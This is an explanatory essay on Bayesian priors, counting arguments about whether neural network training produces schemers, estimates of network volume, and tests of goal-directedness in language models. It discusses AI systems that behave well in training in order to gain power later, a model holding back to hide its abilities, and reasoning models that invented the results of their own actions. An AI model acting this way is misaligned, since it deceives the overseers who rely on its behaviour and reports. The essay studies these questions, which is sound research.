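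The universal prior covers only programs, and the ideal predictor is not a program, so the prior cannot include a world in which somebody uses that predictor to decide what to do. A real predictor is a program, but it has a similar problem. For any such predictor P, another program D can run a copy of P and always output the opposite of what P predicts. If P is a million bits long, D might need only a hundred more bits, because most of D is the copy of P. So every predictor that people could build fails completely on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

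D is unlikely to occur in nature by accident, but an opponent might produce it on purpose. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. A player who could run a copy of the opponent's program would win every round. The opponent would like to do the same, but they can't both succeed.

### The grain of truth problem

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what is actually the case, which for other agents means the policies they actually follow. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a result about infinitely repeated games that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, and every player acts optimally given their beliefs, they end up arbitrarily close to a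 Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own policy.

It is difficult to find priors that meet this condition. If player A considers a set of policies for player B, A's own policy is the best response to that mixture of policies. But B reasons the same way about A, so A's policy has to be in the set that B considers. The set must therefore contain the best responses to mixtures of its own policies.

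A small set of policies can include the best response to the policies in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Defecting is always better for the player who does it, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players repeat the game and consider only policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, and defect from then on", including the policy of never defecting first. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the set.

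Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is enough to spoil this. If the opponent might be playing tit for tat, a player who has defected may want to cooperate again to find out whether the opponent will do the same. None of the original policies ever returns to cooperation, and tit for tat does so only after the opponent has cooperated. The set therefore needs another policy, and the responses to that policy may also be missing from the set.

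Larger sets usually have the same problem. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent typically has to be more powerful than the environment it is predicting, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other. From 1997 onward, John Nachbar and others proved that a set of policies with a grain of truth cannot have certain desirable properties all at once. Before 2016, the only known solutions were for small sets like the one above.

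### An oracle that can toss a coin

The obvious way for one program to predict another is to run it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that this fails if A runs B while B runs A, because neither ever finishes. Any other method of prediction would also fail if a program used it to predict its own action and then did the opposite.

A reflective oracle avoids both problems. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output a 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs may use random numbers and consult the oracle, including about themselves. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it can give either answer or choose one at random.

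A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output a 1 with probability greater than one half, then output a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability q, the program outputs a 1 with probability 1 − q. When q is less than one half, that probability is greater than one half, so the oracle should always have answered yes, and when q is greater than one half, it should always have answered no. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

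This is also how sensible people play matching pennies. Each player can correctly predict that the other will show heads half the time, but not which side the other will show next.

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that includes every computable policy. They prove that a Bayesian average over the set is also in the set, and that the oracle can be used to compute an optimal policy for any environment in the set. Agents that reason about the set can therefore consider one another as hypotheses, and each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the other agents' actual policies a nonzero probability.

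No program can act as a reflective oracle, but some programs can approach one by producing a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right ones. Nobody can tell when the answers have settled, so the result proves that agents can reason consistently about equals but doesn't yet provide a practical method for doing it.

Having a grain of truth is not always enough, either. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The player who wants the sides to match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first player wins two rounds out of three, and each player could win every round by changing policy if the other did not. Neither tries, because each has a prior under which departing from the habit almost certainly means never winning again. Each prior gives the truth some probability, but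 the players never collect the evidence that would make it probable.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agents then experiment enough to correct their priors, and the probability that each is playing a nearly optimal response approaches one.

### Agents that predict themselves

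*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis is an entire universe, including the agent itself. The prior covers every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. Reflective oracles again ensure that the prior contains a grain of truth.

An agent with such a prior can learn about other agents from its own behaviour. Universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions because several agents can share the same program. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

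Suppose that an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to specify. A second agent with an unrelated program takes another 1,000 bits, but an exact copy of the first might take only 10, so the copy is vastly more probable than any particular unrelated agent. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, though, and if all of them are possible agents, their combined probability is still about 1,000 times that of the copy. If the unrelated agents choose between two actions at random, the copy becomes as probable as all of them together after the two agents' choices have matched ten times.

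Predicting itself can change what an agent does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a player should defect under standard game theory, because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. An agent that predicts itself treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. It expects both to cooperate or both to defect, so it cooperates. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because evidence about an action is not the same as influence over it. Having a grain of truth in the prior does not resolve that dispute.

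Christiano's agents remain in the framework because its prior still covers every computable universe, including the simple ones whose inhabitants might try to influence somebody's predictions.

### Why a constant is easier

A parameter does not usually cause a problem of this kind. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

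$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

After 7 heads in 10 tosses, for example, the rule gives a probability of 8/12, or 0.67, that the next toss is heads. This rule is also missing from its own hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a coin with a fixed chance of heads, and the rule's probability changes after every toss. This causes no problem, because the coin does not contain the rule or respond to it.

The predictions can approach the right answer even if the prior gives the true value zero probability. If the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, the prior gives exactly 0.3 a probability of zero, but it gives every interval around 0.3 a positive probability, and that is enough for the predictions to converge.

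The same rule fails if two people use it against each other in matching pennies. Each treats the other as a coin with a fixed chance of heads and shows whichever side would win more often against that coin. But the other player changes sides whenever the counts make it worthwhile, so the assumption of a fixed chance is false no matter how much data they collect.

The constants of nature are like the coin in that their values don't depend on anyone's prediction of them. A hypothesis about the Higgs value therefore has to describe much less than a physicist can know. The disputes over priors for the constants were about which distribution to use, and a short program can calculate any of the candidates.

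Some parameters, such as the number of votes a candidate receives, can change in response to a published forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, so that the result doesn't depend on it. This doesn't work against an opponent who can calculate the forecast without seeing it.

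## Should predictions about a trained network count goals or parameter settings?

A neural network calculates its outputs from its inputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training, most commonly by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each of which usually makes the network do slightly better on its training data. The result is a list of numbers, so one could predict it with a probability distribution over their values, as with the coin or the Higgs value. But some researchers expect advanced networks to have goals, and have tried to predict those goals by counting the ones that would lead to good results in training.

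*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. One much-debated version concerns AI systems that only pretend to behave well.

### Many goals, one behaviour

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. He uses the example of a network that gets a reward for collecting gold coins. At least four kinds of network would earn a high reward:

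- one that wants gold coins in the current task
- one that wants something that nearly always goes together with gold coins
- one that wants the reward itself
- one that wants something unrelated in the long term, such as paperclips, and collects coins so that training leaves its goal alone until it has more power

The first three need fairly specific goals. A schemer's goal could equally be paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that the network understands that people are training it and that pretending is a good strategy. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the networks that do well, and the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer.

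Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. The argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual network, but training might favour one whole class of networks over another. Similarly, if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food most nights because he prefers it.

He also points out that even a huge ratio might be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can at least halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough, and a large training run might have more than a million. But by assumption, schemers get the same reward as the other models, so training can remove them only if they differ in some other way, such as the time they spend working out that they should pretend.

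Carlsmith relies on a version of the counting argument that he calls hazy. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a network to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them all. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Overall, he gives a probability of about 25 percent that a system would be scheming if it had coherent goals, understood its situation and was produced by ordinary methods. The figure does not include the probability that training produces such a system.

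### The same count for addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the counting argument to a case that people can check. A network that has learned its training data may generalize (do well on new data) or overfit (do badly on new data). Only a few rules generalize, while an overfitting network can give almost any answers to new questions, so by this count nearly every network should overfit.

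Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions (complete rules that give an answer to every problem) is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

About 10^430,096,561 of these functions fit all the training problems. Belrose and Pope say that the proportion of them that would answer more than half of the new problems correctly is too small for standard software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet real networks learn to add.

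Networks generalize even though they can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of data. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, although there were bad networks close to the one it found.

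Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, as it did for Pruss's constant. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith replies that people still need some way to reason when they know very little. If all we know is that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it is tempting to give each person a probability of about 1/1,000 of being the murderer, even though nobody picked the murderer by lottery.

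The addition example is a decisive objection to counting functions. It does much less to support a figure of 0.1 percent, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that schemers are rare. To support that figure, Belrose and Pope rely on brief remarks about what networks learn easily. They say that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which makes long chains of reasoning difficult, and that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed. These are real tendencies, but not strict limits. For example, language models already respond very differently to two sentences that differ only by the word "not".

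A network can also generalize well but not as intended. A reader of the essay mentions an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this, which is encouraging, but someone had to know to separate the two goals.

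### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had earlier presented a counting argument for scheming, replied that the mistake was to count functions. He argued for counting parameter settings, or programs, because many of them can produce the same function.

A network with ten parameters that can each be 0 or 1 has 1,024 settings. Suppose 512 of them produce the same function and each of the others produces a unique one, for a total of 513 functions.

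| | Settings | Probability if all functions are equally likely | Probability if all settings are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common function | 512 | 1/513 | 1/2 |
| One particular rare function | 1 | 1/513 | 1/1,024 |
| All the rare functions together | 512 | 512/513 | 1/2 |

Training data then rule out some of the functions. If the common function fits the data and only 64 of the rare ones do, counting functions gives the common one a probability of 1/65, or 0.015. Counting settings gives it 512/576, or 0.89. The two calculations differ only in the prior.

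The same change reverses the prediction for addition. Consider all programs of exactly 100,000 bits, and suppose the instructions for adding take 200 bits. If the program never reads the other 99,800 bits, they can be anything, so 2^99,800 such programs add. A program that memorizes the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits to store them, which leaves at most 2^86,000 programs, including every possible way of answering the remaining 99,999,008 problems. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorize by about 2^13,800 to one.

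This also answers a second parody by Belrose and Pope. In it, they argue that a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting, because an overfitting network could do something very simple outside the training data, such as always giving the same answer. But such a network would still have to store the 992 answers.

Counting and simplicity are closely related because a function with a short program leaves more bits free, so more programs of any given length produce it. One reader asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weights, and another answered that you multiply the number of possibilities by the probability of each. That is correct, but it means we can't conclude anything from a large number of goals without knowing their weights.

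Belrose replied to Hubinger that the right weights come from the distribution engineers use to choose a network's starting parameters, and that using this distribution is not a counting argument. These weights have a much firmer basis than any weights for the constants of nature. Nobody knows of a process that sets those constants, but a random number generator sets a network's starting parameters, and engineers know exactly which distribution it uses. That distribution and the network's architecture (the way its parts are connected) determine how probable each function is at the start, so no one has to choose a computer for measuring description length.

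Hubinger agreed that parameter settings were the right thing to count, but said that nobody yet understands them well enough to count them effectively. He therefore explained how a counting argument could be consistent with generalization, but did not show that most of the suitable settings produce schemers.

### What random parameters compute

In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave random parameters to small networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all functions were equally probable, the chance of finding the same one twice among ten billion networks would be about 10⁻¹⁹. But in a sample of that size, some functions appeared many times, and the common ones were simple, such as giving the same output for every input.

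A preference for simple functions is called a simplicity bias. It has to be strong to make a difference, because the number of functions grows quickly with their complexity. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions with a description length of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. With a weaker bias of 2^(−K/2), the 10-bit functions get a total weight of 2⁵ and the 100-bit functions get 2⁵⁰. Each 10-bit function is still more probable than each 100-bit function, but the total probability of the 100-bit functions is about 2⁴⁵ times higher.

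*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests this on functions of the same kind by varying the spread of the starting parameter values, which changes the strength of the bias toward simple functions. With a small spread, the bias was strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, and networks generalized well when the correct function was simple. With a large spread, the bias was weaker and the networks did worse on new data. The experiment is useful because it changed how much of the starting distribution each function received, while the set of possible functions hardly mattered to the result.

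However, the bias is towards functions that are simple for the network, which may not be the ones with short descriptions in English. "Be helpful" is two words long, but nobody knows how much of a network it would take to produce that behaviour.

### Does training follow the starting distribution?

A function may be common among random networks and still be hard for training to reach. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested how closely a function's frequency among random networks matches how often training finds it. They trained a network from random starting parameters until it classified every training example correctly, then recorded its predicted labels on a separate test set. They treated each complete set of predicted labels as one function. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

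They then compared these frequencies with the same functions' estimated probabilities among random networks that fit the training data. The two agreed closely over many orders of magnitude, although the choice of training method also had some effect. This is good evidence that the starting distribution explains much of what networks learn on simple classification tasks.

It is weaker evidence about schemers. If one network in ten million behaved differently, a million training runs would probably not produce one. A method that identifies functions only by their answers to ordinary test questions would also group a schemer with an honest network, because the schemer would give the expected answers.

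Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the general idea the volume hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training picks a network at random, weighted by its starting probability and by how well it fits the data. They think this is probably false for real networks. SGD does not spread out in this way within a single region of good settings, because it moves much faster in some directions than in others. They find it more plausible that the probability of ending up in a given region of good settings is proportional to that region's starting probability.

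On this view, a training method that makes progress faster may generalize worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this explains why some popular methods that adjust the step size for each parameter often do worse than SGD on new data. By partly cancelling the unevenness in how parameters map to functions, these methods would also reduce the advantage that simple functions have.

### Measuring the volume around a network

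Scherlis and Belrose estimate how much of the starting distribution lies around a particular trained network. They start from the trained parameters, move in a random direction, and find the distance at which the network's predictions have changed by more than a fixed amount. If n is the number of parameters and r(u) is the distance in direction u, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of

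$$r(u)^n$$

over all directions. They also weight the region by the starting distribution. Without this step, many regions would be infinite, because some parameters have no effect on the predictions. In one set of images of handwritten digits, for example, a few pixels were never used.

The large exponent makes the average very hard to estimate. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the distance is 1 percent longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. A few unusual directions account for almost all of the volume, and a random sample will miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simplest estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by finding directions in which the network changes slowly, using records that the training program already keeps.

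For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing a network with nearly the same predictions at random as

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}}$$

The estimate works out to about 39 bits for each of the network's 31 million parameters. Computers commonly store a parameter in 32 bits, so copying out the network would give a shorter description. The estimate therefore cannot be close to the network's true description length.

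The figure also depends on how far predictions may differ and still count as nearly the same. In the experiments, the volume was roughly proportional to the permitted difference raised to the power n/2. Making the permitted difference ten times smaller would therefore make this network about 10^15,500,000 times less probable. Comparisons between two networks of the same size are more meaningful, because both volumes would shrink by about the same factor.

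One such comparison used two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one of them poisoned like Goldstein's networks. The poisoned classifier ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference was visible even on training images, where the two gave practically the same answers. For much of training, however, the poisoned classifier had the larger volume, which fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose think the poisoning at first just slowed learning, which would have kept the volume larger because volumes shrink as a network learns more.

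Scherlis and Belrose hope that such measurements could eventually help to detect scheming. The result with the training images gives this hope some support, because it reveals a hidden difference between networks that behave alike. But they had deliberately trained the poisoned classifier to do badly on a whole set of images, and a schemer might differ much less from an honest network. They also say that it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

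### From a volume to a goal

To predict a network's goal in this way, one would need the volume of all the settings that have the goal. Let V(g) be the probability that random parameters both fit the training data and give the network goal g. Let c(g) be how much more often training reaches such settings than random sampling would. Then

$$P(g \mid \text{training}) = \frac{c(g)\,V(g)}{\sum_h c(h)\,V(h)}$$

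where the sum covers every possible goal h, including having none. The strict counting argument treats c and V as the same for every goal. Nobody has measured either of them for a single goal.

Measuring V(g) requires a rule for deciding which settings have the goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that such a rule exists. They reject the idea that a network has a separate "slot" for its goal, and think that talk of goals only summarizes patterns in behaviour, which is Dennett's predictive reading. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second network picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system might choose a plan in which the staff clean the room forever and never operate, because that plan happens to score best. The system contains an explicit objective, but "avoid lawsuits" describes its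 behaviour poorly. So even finding an objective inside a network would not be enough to predict how it will behave.

The predictive reading does not remove the problem. A schemer and an honest network would behave differently in some situations that training never covers, and V(g) must somehow distinguish between them.

The volume also has to include every region of parameter space where the network has the goal, whereas Scherlis and Belrose measure a region around one network. Some of the other regions contain reordered copies of the same network. In many networks, the units in a layer can change places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, and a layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways. These copies affect all networks of the same design about equally, so they mostly cancel out of a comparison. Completely different ways of producing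 the same goal would not cancel out, and there is no list of them.

A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose that a network does have a separate goal, and that fixing the right one takes b bits of its parameters. A schemer can leave those bits almost free, but it needs s extra bits for the reasoning that leads from an arbitrary goal to good behaviour in training. If a fraction f of all goals would lead to scheming, the odds of a schemer against an honest network are

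$$f \times 2^{\,b-s}$$

Carlsmith points out that both schemers and honest networks would need detailed concepts of things like honesty and reward, so a schemer saves only the bits that select which concept to use as a goal. With a million concepts, that saving is about 20 bits. The table assumes that half of all goals would lead to scheming.

| Extra bits for a schemer's reasoning | Odds of a schemer against an honest network |
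|---|---|
| 0 | 524,288 to 1 |
| 10 | 512 to 1 |
| 19 | 1 to 1 |
| 30 | 1 to 2,048 |

The first row is the strict counting argument, which gives half a million schemer-like goals for each correct one. It assumes that the extra reasoning carries no penalty. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay defends a similar assumption, arguing that a highly capable system would already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming would need little extra machinery. Carlsmith guesses that the penalty for the extra reasoning would outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal, mainly because the reasoning takes time and could lower the system's performance. Both could be right, since the reader's claim is about volume and Carlsmith's is mostly about what training rewards, which would appear in c(g).

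Current measurements are far too crude to settle the matter. A difference of twenty bits is a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude. The estimate for Pythia has an exponent of 360 million, so an error of 0.01 percent in that exponent would be 36,000 orders of magnitude. A useful method would have to measure the difference between two volumes directly, instead of estimating each one and subtracting.

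The correction c(g) is a separate problem. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the region of starting values that leads to a given final behaviour, which would automatically include the effect of training. Developers of the systems that Carlsmith has in mind first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for carrying out tasks. The second stage therefore starts from a trained network rather than random parameters, and the goals it produces depend on that network. The probability of each goal among random parameters could thus be a poor guide to its probability after both stages.

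## What do tests of current AI systems show about their goals?

After training, researchers can test the network itself instead of predicting what it will want. Most tests so far measure how well a system pursues a goal it was given. This is easier than finding out whether it has a goal of its own, but the methods are a start toward that. Two of them date from 2024, and newer tests build on them.

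### Better than random guessing

The measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, also works for a series of decisions. If π_β is a policy with competence β, the score of the actual policy π for a goal U is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\ln \pi_\beta(D \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

where D is a decision, s is what the system observes before making it, and n_D is the number of options. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success.

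The mouse that scored 0.19 for a single decision gets a total of 1.93 if it makes ten decisions and goes toward the cheese in eight of them. Since e^1.93 is about 6.9, these moves are about 6.9 times as probable under the cheese goal as under random guessing. This ratio is larger than the Bayes factor because the observer chose the best value of β after seeing the moves. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the likelihood of the ten moves is 1/495. Their likelihood under random guessing is 1/1,024, so the Bayes factor is about 2.1.

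The best β can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time gets the same 0.19 as one that seeks it equally often. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead, but neither score would show whether it dislikes cheese or is bad at getting it.

One experiment applied a measure of goal-directedness to an agent that has to reach a goal square in a small grid without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered the best policy's score for that goal from 37.8 to 18.9. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. When a computer searched for the goal that best explained the same behaviour, the score for that goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent that wanted only those.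 The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the real one.

Another result is that if a system can influence its final goal only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward that step as toward the final goal. An agent with plans for next week therefore already shows signs of having a goal for tomorrow. This lets an observer find evidence of goals without waiting a week, but a high score may be for a goal that the system pursues only as a means to another.

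The measure is hard to apply to a language model. A score based on the text it writes would mean little, because the model's goal could be to write exactly that text. The observer has to pick something outside the text that the model can affect, and may pick the wrong thing.

### A classifier for sparse training

Xu and Rivera also tried to extend their method from small artificial worlds to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. To do this, they needed a counterpart to sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere.

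Researchers further trained copies of a model on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Others received feedback on only one random token, as a substitute for a sparse reward. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. The classifier could still separate them when both kinds had been trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that had received feedback on ten tokens in between.

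This shows that the amount of feedback changes the network in a way that a classifier can detect. It is much less clear whether this change has anything to do with goals. A policy for a sparse reward has to plan because the reward is several moves away, but a model that gets feedback on one random token is still learning to predict the next token. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise how much feedback a model received.

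### Does the model do its best?

A system can fail at a task because it is not trying or because it is not able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has toward a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

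Here R is the model's result on a task, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block's height, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent, so a good estimate takes several measurements. To find R_full, Everitt and colleagues first test each ability separately. For example, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the blocks that seem tallest.

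| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite distractions and actions that sometimes go wrong | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
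| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

Suppose two blocks picked at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If a model's measuring errors limit it to 16.8 and it actually reaches 16.35, it has gained 1.35 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that is worse at measuring might have a limit of 16.4. If it reaches that limit, it scores 1, even though its towers are only 0.05 centimetres taller.

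In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. No model clearly reached a score of 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could have been due to chance. The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, and three of the five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be. Its output included a remark that it should probably measure again, but it then built towers that were not the best ones.

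The larger tasks also involve longer conversations, which can make language models perform worse. Everitt and colleagues checked this with the Gemini models by leading them through the parts of a task one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain their failures.

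The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level it was capable of, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

This is good evidence that the models differ in some stable way apart from ability, but it is harder to say what the difference is. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly. A model would take few measurements if its goal of building a tall tower were weak, or if it had that goal but also aimed to finish quickly. It would also take few if it had a habit of measuring everything once, and that habit would produce similar scores across tasks too. The experiment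 can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that watching someone lose at chess can't show whether they played badly or wanted to lose.

The score also depends on the model doing its best when Everitt and colleagues test its abilities. They assume that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, which is plausible for towers of blocks. But a model that held back equally on both tasks would score 1, because R_full would be too low by the same amount. That would be a serious flaw in a test of a system that might hide its abilities.

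All eight models are now well behind the best ones. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions. The scores are a poor guide to current systems, but researchers can still use the method to test them.

### A map inside the model

A network may behave the same way whether or not it contains a plan, so some researchers also examine its internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The model received a text description of a whole grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes.

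On the smallest grids, 97 percent of the model's moves were among the best available, compared with 79 percent on the largest. The figure was 100 percent in open rooms and 67 percent in mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This counts against explaining the model as a simple device, such as one with a tendency to move right, because such a device would have done much better on some versions of a grid than on others.

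Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its bad moves were toward the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took the key in 67 percent of attempts. Its success rate was 71 percent with the key and 76 percent without it, but in about 100 attempts a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

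They suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys are associated with progress in games. "It wants to reach the goal square" therefore describes the model's behaviour well but incompletely. An observer who had seen the model only on grids with locked doors would have had no reason to suspect that the description was incomplete.

The researchers looked for a map of the grid inside the model using a probe, a small separate network that learns to read some fact from another network's activations. The probe correctly identified what was in each square about 70 percent of the time, and it located the goal and the model's own position with an average error of less than two squares. A simpler, linear probe reached only 39 percent on grids where the first reached 76 percent, so the activations contain the information, but not in a simple form.

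The decoded map may explain some of the model's mistakes, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the grid as the model represents it. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves were best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, but some of the matches must be luck, because two of the four moves are often equally good and a small error in a position can change which two. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (87 percent against 82.5 percent).

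The probes could also detect some of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about a grid, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent before the reasoning and 25 percent for a random guess. The best probe predicted five moves in a row correctly 7 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The five-move predictions were more accurate before the reasoning than after it, which suggests that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the whole route to the next step.

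A probe can find information that the model might not use. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places in the text where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is much like showing the model a different grid. So the decoded map may be a by-product of whatever guides the moves.

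A larger obstacle to using the method for hidden goals is that nobody has a set of networks labelled with those goals. Training the probe required thousands of examples labelled with the right answer. The researchers could label these easily because they had made the grids and written the goal into the prompt.

### Is there a goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, think that probes face a deeper problem. Different networks can produce the same goal-directed behaviour in completely different ways, so what a probe learns from one network may be useless for another. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. Their example is a mouse that has learned to find cheese but only knows that it is looking for something yellow. A probe would find "yellow" and miss the cheese. (The probe would arguably be right, as anyone could confirm by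 putting a lemon in the maze.)

The paper also cites research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task. If an animal can reach a goal by following the usual sequence of steps, it may not need a separate representation of the goal.

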